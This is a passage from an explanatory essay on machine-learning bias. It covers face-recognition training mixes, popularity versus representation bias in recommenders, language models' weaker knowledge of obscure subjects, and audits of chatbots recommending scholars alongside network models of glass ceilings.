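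Even with equal training data from all four groups, the error rate for African faces was 1.64 times that for white faces. The model trained without white faces had the smallest gaps between groups, but it was less accurate for every group than the model trained on all four, so choosing by gaps alone would have meant picking a less accurate model.

An earlier study had already looked for a better mix than the equal one. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, trained models on 89 mixes of the same four groups, always with 5,000 people and 18 pictures of each. They measured bias by the variance of the four accuracies, where 0 means that all are equal. (This is a spread between groups, not the variance in a group's error.)

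| Training mix | African | Asian | White | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, about 23% each of the others | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |

The unequal mix has the same mean accuracy as the equal one and a much lower variance. This comparison is shaky, because moving about 84 of the 5,000 people from the African to the Indian group raises the variance from 8.2 to 12.2, so chance clearly plays a large part. The wider pattern is more convincing. Of the 44 unequal mixes closest to the equal one, 39 had a lower variance than it did, and the five with a higher variance all had extra white faces.

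The same study shows that accuracy depends on much more than how many people from each group are in the training data. A model trained only on white faces was 76.4% accurate on Asian faces, but one trained only on Asian faces reached 71.8%. Gwilliam and colleagues point out that faces fill more of the picture in the Asian and Indian training sets than in the test set. They also added 12,500 pictures of one group to a base set, either of people already in the set or of new people. Adding pictures of people already in the set raised accuracy more in all but one comparison. Extra pictures of white people raised accuracy on African and white faces almost equally.

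Two data sets with equal shares of each group can have different effects on demographic differences. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) trained models that compress pictures of faces. Training on one racially balanced data set reduced the difference in quality between groups at some compression levels. Training on another, FairFace, did not reduce it and sometimes increased it, perhaps because its faces are turned at more varied angles. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that a face can belong to an ethnic category to a greater or lesser degree, so equal numbers of people per category do not make a data set balanced.

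Balancing by sex has given similar results. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (2022) reports an earlier finding that using equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of pictures of each, reduces the accuracy gap but does not eliminate it.

### Pictures by country

The evidence about countries is weaker. Shankar and colleagues' *No Classification without Representation* (2017) compared how models classified pictures from 15 countries, but this kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of a shortage of data from the effects of other differences between the pictures.

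*GeoDE* (2023) collected pictures of 40 kinds of object from six world regions and trained two models on 38,353 pictures each. The first model used only ImageNet pictures. The second used 8,533 ImageNet pictures and 29,820 of the new ones, 4,970 from each region. The second model was significantly more accurate in every region.

Since the total was the same, the gain came from the kind of pictures. But the test pictures came from the same new collection, so the second model may have improved because its training pictures were taken in the same way. An improvement in every region fits that explanation at least as well as it fits the explanation that the new pictures covered missing regions. Telling the two explanations apart would require leaving out one region at a time, as Huber and colleagues did with ethnic groups.

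GeoDE also evaluates CLIP, a large vision-language model trained on captioned images from the web. For 31 of the 40 objects, CLIP's accuracy in at least one region fell outside the range expected from its overall accuracy. This shows that the model's accuracy differs by region, but not why.

### Predicting when the mix matters

Each group's share of the training data matters greatly in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose that the shares matter when a model encodes the two groups differently. Their simplest example is a model that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. If the groups are red digits and green digits, colour is irrelevant to the task, and a model trained further on red digits alone also does well on green ones. If the groups are digits below five and digits from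 five up, the model has to recognise different shapes for each group, and it fails on whichever group is missing.

To measure how differently a model encodes two groups, they compare the encodings of cases with the same right answer. The *total variation distance* between the two groups' distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose the distance is at most ε, and a team retrains only the model's last layer on two different mixes. Alloula and colleagues prove that a group's accuracy can then change by no more than

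2ε + the change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by half a percentage point, no mix can change either group's accuracy by more than 4.5 points.

They tested the idea on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments by retraining models on 11 data mixes of the same size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The X-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether the retraining data contained no old patients or only old patients. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its retraining data had none from that source. The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share. Some groups that were rare in the original training data, or had poor results at the start, gained almost nothing.

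CheXagent, which learned from images and text, and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, which learned from images, are large radiology models that had each trained on over a million images. Balancing the data for their further training by gender or race also had little effect, while balancing by X-ray angle or procedure raised accuracy by two to three percentage points.

These results are compatible with the larger effects that Larrazabal and colleagues found. In most of Alloula and colleagues' tests, the model had already trained on a random mix of patients, and only its last layer changed. When they trained whole models from the start, the effect of the mix was up to ten times as large. A small effect of rebalancing is therefore not evidence that a group could have been missing from the beginning without harm. Alloula and colleagues also tested coarse groups, such as white and non-white, which can hide a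 shortage of data about a smaller group.

### Attributing a gap

A gap is due to under-representation to the extent that more data about the group would close it. To find out, a team can vary the number of the group's records, retrain several times on different random draws, and measure each group's error on the same test data. The shape of the result points to the cause:

| As the group's records increase | Likely cause of its extra error | What helps |
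|---|---|---|
| Its error keeps falling towards the other group's | too little data | more records of the group |
| Its error settles at a higher level, but a more flexible model lowers it | a model that fits the group badly | a different model |
| Its error settles at a higher level with every model | noise, or faulty labels in the test data | more features, or better labels |
| Its error against the labels falls, but independent checks show no improvement | labels that are wrong for the group | new labels |

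An accuracy gap between groups can have several causes. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without African faces was 14.6 percentage points less accurate for African than for white faces. With equal data the gap was 2.8 points, so leaving out African faces caused about 12 points of the original gap. The cause of the remaining 2.8 points is unclear. If African faces are harder to learn from the available pictures, equal numbers may not be enough, and adding more African faces might close the gap. The only way to find out is to add more until accuracy on them stops rising.

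The sex gap for skin lesions also passes the test, since it disappeared when men and women had equal shares of the training data. The age gap fails it, at least for the age mixes that Raumanns and colleagues tried. The pneumothorax gap on NIH also fails, since it remained when every training image came from a woman.

The team can run a version of this test without collecting new data, by training on an eighth, a quarter, a half and then all of the group's records and checking whether the error is still falling at the end. The heart-attack researcher could have done this before looking for more patients. It would have misled her colleague, because the error against the raters' scores would have fallen as he added records. He would have needed a test label from another source, such as how well the technicians did the job once hired.

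## Whether popularity bias is a kind of representation bias

An obscure film in a viewing log resembles a small group of patients in a medical data set. The system has few records about it and may serve it badly as a result. One could therefore argue that popularity bias is simply representation bias in a population of films:

1. Representation bias occurs when a development sample contains too few examples of part of a population and the model then works badly for part of the use population.
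2. A population can consist of things as well as people.
3. The logs from which recommender systems learn contain few examples of unpopular items.
4. The systems then serve those items badly by recommending them too little.
5. Popularity bias is therefore representation bias in a population of items.

The claim that representation bias can apply to things as well as people is sound. Suresh and Guttag refer to a target population "of people or things", and ImageNet is a sample of pictures. The other steps in the argument are open to dispute.

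### Who writes as if this were so

Mansoury, Duijvestijn and Mourabet (2023), in *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems*, describe popularity bias as a few popular items being "over-represented in the input data" while most others are under-represented. In their MovieLens data, 6,040 people rated 3,706 films, and the 44 most popular films, about 1% of the total, received more than 10% of the ratings. They say this skew often leads systems to recommend popular items too much, which they call *exposure bias*. However, their terminology is inconsistent, because they also use "popularity bias" for the excessive recommendations themselves.

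The NIST glossary by Schwartz and colleagues calls popularity bias "a form of selection bias" in which popular items get more exposure and "less popular items are under-represented", but it doesn't specify where. The glossary cites *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2019), which describes these items as under-represented "in the recommendations". Without those three words, the definition seems to describe a faulty sample. That reading has some basis, since the paper also mentions popularity bias in rating data.

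### When the skew reflects real tastes

Some films have larger audiences because more people like them. Klimashevskaia and colleagues call this existing skew the *natural bias* in the data. If 60 of 100 viewers prefer one film, a log with 60 viewings of it is accurate, so it seems odd to call the other films under-represented.

Suresh and Guttag's definition can handle this objection because it can apply to an obscure film in an accurate log, just as it applies to pregnant people who make up 5% of a random sample. The same reply doesn't work under NIST's definitions, which class popularity bias as selection bias and define representation bias by non-random sampling. An accurate log has neither selection bias nor representation bias in NIST's sense.

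NIST's definition makes more sense if the log is supposed to represent people's opinions of films instead of their viewings. If everyone in MovieLens had rated every film, there would be about 22.4 million ratings. Abdollahpouri and colleagues, who used the same collection, report 1,000,209, about 4.5% of that. People supplied more than a third of the possible ratings for the 44 most popular films and about 4% for the rest. People choose what to watch and tend to rate what they like, so the missing opinions probably differ from the recorded ones. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*. The log therefore has selection bias as a sample of opinions, even if it records every viewing correctly.

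### Bias in the data or in the recommendations

Most researchers use "popularity bias" to describe a system's recommendations, not its data. Klimashevskaia and colleagues separate the bias from its sources and name representation bias as one possible source, for instance when a team trains a system on users who do not resemble the rest. On this view, popularity bias can result from representation bias but is not a kind of it.

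A defender of the argument can reply that representation bias also includes an effect, because Suresh and Guttag apply the term only if the model then fails. A skewed log and the poor recommendations it leads to could together be one case of representation bias. The reply is fair, but it assumes that favouring popular items is always a failure caused by too few examples.

Popularity bias need not be a kind of representation bias. Suppose the log of the five-film catalogue is a thousand times larger, with 60,000 viewings of the popular film and 10,000 of each of the others. The popular film is still the best guess for a new viewer, so a system that developers reward for correct guesses will show it to all of them. Ten thousand viewings are enough to estimate how many people like an obscure film, and ten million would lead to the same recommendation if viewings of the popular film grew in proportion.

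This strategy also scores well on real data. Mansoury and colleagues held back a fifth of each user's MovieLens ratings and checked what share of the ten films recommended to each user were among them. Recommending the most popular films to everyone scored 18.6%. One standard personalised method scored 18.3% and another 10.8%, though the best reached 31.5%.

The algorithm also affects how strongly a system favours popular items. In 2019 Abdollahpouri and colleagues trained several algorithms on the same 80% of the MovieLens ratings and tuned them to a similar precision of around 0.1. Methods that rely on similar users or similar films recommended a film more often the more ratings it had. One method based on *matrix factorisation*, which describes each user and film by a short list of learned numbers, showed no significant link between a film's number of ratings and how often it was recommended.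 Since the ratings were the same, the difference must come from the algorithms.

The effect on users also fits the simple argument badly. Abdollahpouri and colleagues called the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films among their ratings "niche users". These users had rated more films on average than the others, so the systems had more data about each of them. Yet every algorithm recommended them films that were more popular on average than those they had rated, and the proportional increase was larger than for other users. The argument could still hold if the systems lacked data about the films these users like, which is possible. Part of the difference is also arithmetic, because a list of popular films is a bigger proportional increase for someone who had rated obscure ones.

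An algorithm needs a skew before it can amplify one, which is another reason to count popularity bias as representation bias. But Suresh and Guttag classify the amplification separately, as *learning bias*, when modelling choices widen differences in performance. For example, compressing a model to save memory tends to keep information about frequent features and lose information about rare ones. Changing the mix of the data can help, but so can changing what the developers reward the model for.

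### Items the system rarely showed

An item may have few interactions because the recommender system seldom showed it, whereas no image classifier caused ImageNet's shortage of pictures from India.

This objection is weaker than it seems. Suresh and Guttag's definition does not depend on why examples are missing, and a system that decides which films people see in effect draws an uneven sample. The feedback loop therefore makes "selection bias" a better description of the log.

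However, it also suggests a third label. Suppose the popular film got its 60 viewings from 600 showings and an obscure film got its 10 from 20:

| Film | Showings | Viewings | Viewings per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Obscure | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The popular film looks six times as attractive as the obscure one when measured by viewings, but the obscure film looks five times as attractive when measured by viewings per showing. If the system keeps showing them in the same proportions, a log twice as long will contain about 120 viewings of the popular film and 20 of the obscure one, so the ratio of viewings will still be six to one.

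Suresh and Guttag describe a similar case in which a factory site that monitors its workers more strictly records more errors, which then seem to justify more monitoring. They class this as measurement bias. An item's view count is likewise a poor measure of its appeal, because it depends partly on how often the item is shown. Engineers can correct for this by dividing views by the number of times the item was shown.

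The film also has too little data. With only 20 showings, the 50% estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Only more showings can reduce that error, so the team has to change what the system recommends before it can collect the missing data.

### What language models know about obscure subjects

The two biases are hardest to separate in language models. A model is more likely to make mistakes about an obscure river than about the Yangtze, so popularity matters even though the model is not recommending anything.

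In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on quiz questions depends on its training text. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "Where was Dante born?" BLOOM, a large model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. On a similar set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on the obscure ones, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

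Kandpal and colleagues then trained a smaller model twice. Before the second run, they removed the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with. This is strong evidence that the shortage of text causes the errors, although the second model was also slightly worse overall because it trained for fewer steps.

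Newer models know far more, but a gap remains. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had three models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They ranked the subjects by views of their English Wikipedia pages, then used software to split each text into separate claims and check these against Wikipedia. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported was:

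| Subject | Llama 3 8B, popular | Llama 3 8B, rare | GPT-5, popular | GPT-5, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Disasters | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Cars | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

GPT-5 did about as well on rare subjects as the much smaller Llama model did on popular ones, but it still scored 14 to 25 points lower on rare subjects than on popular ones. The size of this gap is uncertain, because it shrank by almost half when the checker could also consult pages from a Wikipedia search. That was mostly because GPT-5's scores on popular subjects fell, so the extra pages may have confused the checker. GPT-5 also did worse on rare subjects in a simpler test of river lengths. Its typical error, compared with the database Wikidata, was 51 km for popular rivers and 99 km for rare ones, even though the popular rivers are longer on average.

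Models may do worse on rare facts more because they fail to recall them than because they never stored them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them with subject and answer reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without working through the question first. For the leading models, popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 in recall.

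Part of this contrast comes from the tests. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions, and a test that nearly every fact passes cannot reveal a large gap. The finding still matters for choosing a remedy, because letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, with especially large gains for rare facts. Errors caused by a shortage of examples can therefore sometimes be fixed without adding more examples.

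Popularity does not affect every model in the same way. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 subjects by the number of statements about them in Wikidata. Llama 4 Scout's claims were correct 51% to 54% of the time for popular, middling and obscure subjects. But it gave less than a tenth of the available facts in every group, so its knowledge had little room to fall as subjects became more obscure. Statement counts also measure popularity differently from page views, and Braslavski and colleagues found that measures of popularity are not interchangeable.

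Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model documents to consult, known as *retrieval*, made its accuracy less dependent on the training text, though a mild dependence remained. The software that finds the documents is often a trained model too, and its own training data can have shortages. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), such retrievers do much worse than an older keyword method on simple questions about named subjects, and mainly handle subjects that were common in their training.

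The reference collection can also have gaps. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about pictures using Wikipedia and Wikidata. The system correctly answered 74.3% of questions about subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month, and 41.2% for subjects with fewer than 100. Among 1,200 failures classified by hand, the subject was missing from the collection in 26%, and in another 12.1% the system failed to find material that was there.

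### Which label fits

Errors about obscure subjects are a form of representation bias in which the population consists of things rather than people. The training text has few examples of the subject, the model does worse on it, and the retraining experiment links the errors to the lack of examples. If popularity bias means favouring popular items, the term would be misleading here, because a person who asks about a particular river has already chosen the subject. The model would show popularity bias if the same person asked it to suggest a river to visit and it kept naming the most famous ones.

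The two labels come apart in recommender systems as well:

| Case | Representation bias | Favours popular items |
|---|---|---|
| Too few ratings of a niche film to match it with viewers, so the system shows them a hit | yes | yes |
| Ample data on every film, but the system shows every new viewer the hit | no | yes |
| Language model makes more errors about an obscure river that a user names | yes | no |
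| Uneven log, but enough data on every film and well-matched recommendations | no | no |

Popularity bias is not a kind of representation bias, because the second case has popularity bias without representation bias. This is still true if popularity bias is defined as a skew in the data. The last case would then count as popularity bias but not as representation bias, since the system works well for every film.

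The argument is right in the first case, which may be common because most items in a long tail have little data. To check for this case, a developer can collect more ratings of the neglected films and retrain the system. If the system still favours the hits as strongly as before, the developer should look at the algorithm and at what the training rewards.

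## How popularity bias and demographic differences combine

Suppose a field has 1,000 scholars, 200 of them women, and 10 of its 100 most cited scholars are women. A website recommends those 100 as the field's experts. Women make up 20% of the field but 10% of the list, although the website's software has no data on anyone's gender. The list includes 90 of the 800 men (11.25%) and 10 of the 200 women (5%), so it does not satisfy demographic parity.

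Part of the shortfall comes from women's lower average citation counts, and part from the website's bias toward the most cited scholars. To separate the two, suppose that the top 100 scholars have 500 citations each and the other 900 have 50 each. The 10 women in the top 100 and the 190 women outside it then have 10 × 500 + 190 × 50 = 14,500 of the field's 95,000 citations, or 15.3%.

| How the website picks scholars | Expected share of women |
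|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| In proportion to their citations | 15.3% |
| The 100 most cited | 10% |

A website that showed scholars in proportion to their citations would under-represent women by 4.7 percentage points. The other 5.3 points of the shortfall come from showing only the top 100 scholars. If 20 of those 100 were women, a website that showed only them would favour famous scholars just as strongly but would not under-represent women.

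So a preference for popular people produces a demographic difference when one group is scarce among the most popular people. Women could be scarce there for many reasons, including discrimination or the small number of women who entered the field decades ago. A mathematical model of networks shows that this scarcity can also arise when nobody differs in ability.

### How a minority drops out of the top ranks

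Avin, Mathieu and colleagues (2015), in *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, model a network that grows by one person at a time, such as students choosing mentors:

1. A new student arrives, who is a woman with probability r (less than a half) and otherwise a man.
2. The student picks someone already in the network. A person with twice as many connections is twice as likely to be picked.
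3. If the two have the same gender, they connect. If not, they connect with probability ρ, and otherwise the student picks again.
4. The student is now part of the network, and later arrivals can choose them as a mentor.

The preference for one's own group in the third step is called *homophily*. There is no homophily if ρ is 1, and the groups never mix if ρ is 0.

Suppose that 20% of new students are women (r = 0.2), that students give mentors of the other gender a weight of ρ = 0.25, and that women start with 20% of all connections. A female student then has a 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 50% chance of getting a female mentor, and a male student has a (0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 5.9% chance. Of 100 new students, 20 women and 80 men, female mentors get about 10 + 4.7 = 14.7, instead of the 20 they would get without the preference. Men and women prefer their own gender equally strongly,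 but this disadvantages female mentors because most of the students are men.

The loss carries over, because later students choose mentors by their existing connections. Each new connection has two ends, one at the student and one at the mentor. In the long run, women's share α of all the ends satisfies

2α = r + r × α / (α + ρ(1 − α)) + (1 − r) × ρα / (ρα + 1 − α)

The first term on the right is for female students' own ends of their connections, the second is for female students who choose female mentors, and the third is for male students who choose female mentors. With the numbers above, α is 0.162, so the 20% of people who are female have 16.2% of the connections.

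The shortfall is larger among the best-connected members because early differences compound. In this example, while the network grows a hundredfold, an existing woman's connections grow about sixfold and an existing man's about elevenfold. Avin and colleagues prove that whenever r is between 0 and a half and ρ is between 0 and 1, the ratio of women to men among the best connected eventually falls towards zero. They call this a *glass ceiling effect*.

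They also prove that the effect disappears if the groups are equally large, if nobody prefers their own group, or if the groups never mix. A stricter version of the effect, which compares the two groups' average squared numbers of connections, disappears if newcomers pick people at random, regardless of connections. *Chasm in Hegemony* (2021) analyses a related model, in which a glass ceiling arises only if the preference for one's own group affects the choices that favour the well connected, not just random choices.

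Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, study nearly the same model but let each newcomer make several connections. They describe the preference by a number h, which is 0.5 when people ignore group membership and 1 when they connect only within their group. (A ρ of 0.25 corresponds to an h of 0.8.) Solving their equations for a 20% minority, an h of 0.8 and ten connections per newcomer gives these long-run shares:

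| Part of the network | Minority's share |
|---|---|
| Everybody | 20% |
| All connections | 16.2% |
| Best-connected 10% of people | about 11% |
| Best-connected 1% of people | about 5% |

The third row is close to the example of 1,000 scholars, with 10 women among the top 100.

A stronger preference for one's own group is not always worse for the minority. Karimi and colleagues find that minority members' ability to gain connections is lowest near h = 0.8 and recovers fully at h = 1, where each group competes only with itself. The minority gains if people prefer the other group. At h = 0, a 20% minority has half of all connection ends, since every connection links the two groups.

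### Does the model fit real networks?

Avin and colleagues tested their model on a network of 434,232 computer science students and mentors, identified from a database of publications. Women made up 21% of the network but less than 15% of people with at least two connections, and their share kept falling as the number of connections rose. The network had 101,607 mentoring pairs of a man and a woman, fewer than the roughly 110,777 expected by chance.

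The model predicts this pattern, but part of it could have a simpler explanation. Women's share of the network grew over the 30 years of data, while the model assumes their share of new arrivals stays constant. Mentors with many students have usually been in the field for a long time, so they entered it when fewer women did. Fewer of them would be women even if every student had chosen a mentor without regard to gender.

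Karimi and colleagues' estimates also suggest that gender homophily in computer science is mild. In a collaboration network of 280,200 researchers, 22.6% of them women, they estimated h at 0.57 for women and 0.56 for men. The same calculation as before gives about 18% women in the best-connected tenth, a shortfall of less than 5 points. They also found that women's actual share at the top was slightly below their share of the network. The largest shortfall in their four real networks was in physics citations, where the two groups were research topics, not people.

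In the network model, homophily and popularity together can produce a glass ceiling, but the evidence doesn't show that they account for most of one. A halving like the one in the example would need a much stronger preference than Karimi and colleagues measured, or additional causes.

Recommender systems can add to the effect. *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) extends the model so that some connections come from suggestions. The software finds each suggestion by taking two random steps through the network from a random person, which tends to lead to well-connected people. The suggestions amplified existing inequality between the groups but did not create inequality where there was none.

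### Whose tastes the system serves

Recommenders can also work better for some demographic groups of users than for others. In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) tested recommenders on a film data set and a music data set and measured how useful the recommendations were to users of different ages and genders. They found differences between groups in both data sets, and larger groups sometimes, but not always, got better recommendations. They also found that demographic effects interact with popularity bias in a way they call complex and "likely detrimental".

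Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, reproduced and extended the study. Recommendations were less useful the older the user was, and less useful for women than for men. They were more useful for users from countries with more people in the data. The strongest predictors of usefulness were how much a person used the service and how popular the items they consumed were, and both differed significantly between demographic groups.

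A small example shows how popularity could produce such a gap by itself. Suppose a system makes useful recommendations 50% of the time for people with mainstream tastes and 20% of the time for people with niche tastes, whatever their age. If 80% of younger users and 40% of older users have mainstream tastes, the rates are

- younger: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%
- older: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%

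Comparing only people with the same tastes would show no age gap at all. The older users would still be getting worse recommendations.

Neither study fully separates the two factors. Ekstrand and colleagues' results count against the simple explanation that a system serves each group according to its size, but an interaction with popularity bias does not show how much of a gap popularity causes. Neophytou and colleagues come closer because they compare several predictors for the same users, but a good predictor need not be a cause. Poor recommendations may lead someone to use a service less, in which case low usage is partly a result of the problem.

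Both studies also score recommenders on stored data, which tends to reward popular items, so part of a measured gap could come from the evaluation method. A clearer test would be to make a system favor popular items less, ask users what they think of the new recommendations, and check whether the gap between groups shrinks.

### Language models that recommend scholars

Like the website in the example, a chatbot asked for experts in a field has to choose whom to name. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six openly available models to recommend physicists and compared the answers with publication records from the American Physical Society and OpenAlex, a database of research papers. The models favoured highly cited and productive scholars, reproduced the male majority in physics, over-represented White scholars and under-represented Asian ones.

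The lists reproduced the field's male majority, which is different from exaggerating it. A later audit nevertheless cites the same study as evidence that models over-represent men.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in a study also called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, extended the test to 22 models. They sent each question twice a day for 31 days and inferred the recommended physicists' gender and ethnicity from their names. They measured *diversity* as the logarithm of the effective number of species divided by the logarithm of the number of categories, so an even spread scores 1. They measured *parity* as the overlap between each group's share of the list and its share of all physicists in the database, calculated as in DSAP.

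Both range from 0 to 1, but they reward different lists. In the field with 20% women, they come out as follows:

| Women in a list of 100 | Diversity | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

By parity, the list with 10 women is better than the one with 50, because it is closer to the field.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez then changed things that a user can control. When they raised the *temperature*, which makes a model's answers more random, the lists varied more from day to day. But the lists' diversity and parity hardly changed, so the models were in effect naming different people of much the same sort.

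Asking for equal numbers of men and women made the lists more diverse by gender, with little change in parity. This could happen if the lists went from too few women to too many, since lists with 5 and 35 women both have a parity of 0.85 in the example. The request also lowered the share of names that matched a real physicist in the database, and asking only for women lowered it most. This may be because the models contain less information about less famous people and so make more mistakes when they have to go beyond the usual names.

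Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested Gemini models with and without web search. With search, accuracy stayed the same or rose a little. The recommended scholars became slightly more alike in their careers and less diverse by gender and ethnicity, while parity mostly stayed the same. None of the changes improved both accuracy and parity.

In a third study, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) audited 43 models in six disciplines, from biology to sociology. They combined three languages, five countries, two roles for the person asking and several kinds of request into 2,160 prompts, and sent each prompt to each model ten times, for 928,800 queries. About 86% of the answers were usable. They measured popularity bias by counting how many of the recommended scholars were in the top third of their reference population by publications or citations.

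They then estimated how much of the variation in each measure came from each factor:

| Measure | Number of scholars requested | Country in the prompt | Which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender parity | 16% | 2% | 4% |
| Ethnic parity | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| Ethnic diversity | 1% | 24% | 2% |
| Share of highly published scholars | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Share of highly cited scholars | 0% | 6% | 3% |

The country given in the prompt affected who appeared in the lists more than the choice of model, the prompt's language or the role of the person asking, all of which made little difference. When the prompt gave Japan as the model's location, the answers contained the most prominent scholars and the narrowest range of ethnicities and countries. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that databases may merge different people with the same romanised name, making one person look more prominent than they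 are.

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that the effect of list length is largely arithmetic. In a field with 20% women, a single recommendation has a parity of 0.8 if the scholar is a man and 0.2 if she is a woman. Random picking gives an average parity of 0.68 for one scholar and 0.90 for ten. In the audit, asking for ten scholars instead of one raised gender parity by about 0.20. Random picking would raise it by roughly as much, so the improvement is not evidence that the models chose more fairly.

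Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues measured popularity bias and demographic parity on the same lists but did not test whether one explains the other. That test would require another reference distribution, the share of women among equally prominent scholars. In the 1,000-scholar field, women are 20% of all scholars and 10% of the 100 most cited. If a chatbot's list consists of scholars as highly cited as those 100 and is 10% women, fame accounts for the whole shortfall. If the list is 5% women, fame accounts for the drop from 20% to 10%, and something else has to explain the rest.

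Other audits look at papers and collaborators. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that Algaba and colleagues found that models asked for references reproduce human citation habits but favour highly cited papers even more. *Remembering unequally* (2026) asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8×7B to list scholars' co-authors. The lists were more accurate for highly cited scholars, but the advantage was smaller in clinical medicine and for parts of Africa. This resembles the errors about obscure rivers more than popularity bias in recommendations, because the models weren't choosing whom to recommend.

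### Tests with invented names

Researchers can remove the effect of fame by using fictional authors. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), Jiangen He had language models choose references from lists of candidate papers with invented author names. The models tended to prefer papers with male authors. They also favoured whichever gender was in the majority on the list.

An invented author has no citations, so individual fame cannot explain the preference for men. Popularity may still play an indirect role if models have learned to associate men's names with highly cited work. But a system that responds to the name itself would still favor men if men and women were equally cited, whereas the website, which uses only citations, would not. Separately, the models' preference for the majority would push the share of men above 80% in a field that is 80% men, even if the models had no preference for men as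 such.

The evidence for a preference for men is mixed. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked three models for 50 real papers or 50 real scholars in a given field, and repeated each request at three times of day. The gender mix of the recommended authors was close to the real one, with no significant preference for men. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because naming real scholars from memory is a different task from choosing among unfamiliar names on a list. Barolo and colleagues' finding that models reproduced the male majority in physics is closer to the result of *Who Gets Recommended?*.

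*Prestige over merit* (2025) separates the effect of an author's name from that of their institution's prestige. It had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, review the same manuscript under 40 invented names, four institutions and ten fields. It repeated each combination 50 times, producing 80,000 reviews for each of five prompts. The model favoured prestigious institutions, which the manuscript's quality cannot explain because the manuscript never changed. This preference could also produce a demographic difference even if the model ignored names, if fewer women or members of an ethnic minority work at those institutions.

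### Why reducing popularity bias is not automatically fairer

If a preference for famous scholars keeps women off the list, a natural remedy is to recommend less famous ones. However, Klimashevskaia and colleagues argue that giving unpopular items more exposure is fairer only when there is a specific reason for it.

The 1,000-scholar field shows that the two problems can also change independently. With 500 citations for each of the top 100 scholars and 50 for everybody else, four possible lists compare as follows:

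| List of 100 scholars | Average citations | Women |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 most cited | 500 | 10 |
| The same list, but with 10 of the men replaced by less cited women | 455 | 20 |
| 90 men and 10 women from outside the top 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 scholars picked at random | 95 | 20 (expected) |

The third list has no famous scholars, but its shortfall of women is as large as the first list's. A developer who looked only at popularity would consider it a great improvement. The second list matches the field's gender mix but still consists mostly of famous people, so it doesn't help a talented man whom nobody cites.

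Replacing famous scholars with obscure ones at random helps women as a group, since women are 21% of the 900 scholars outside the top 100. But 79% of the newcomers would be men. If the reason for the change is that women had fewer chances to become known, most of the benefit goes to men, to whom that reason doesn't apply.

The network model provides the kind of reason that Klimashevskaia and colleagues ask for. Its members do not differ in ability, so a minority member with few connections has lost out only through other people's choices. Karimi and colleagues suggest that ranking software could correct for this by using a different cut-off for each group. With a 20% minority and an h of 0.8, the best-connected tenth have at least about 32 connections. Cut-offs of about 25 for the minority and 34 for the majority would admit a tenth of each. This correction is fair only to the extent that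 other people's choices cause the difference in connections, and in a real field some of the difference may have other causes. The software also needs data on who belongs to which group, which the website in the example did not have.

Avin and colleagues prefer to change who enters the field, because the glass ceiling in their model disappears when the groups are equally large. This addresses the cause, but slowly, because people who joined earlier keep their connections.

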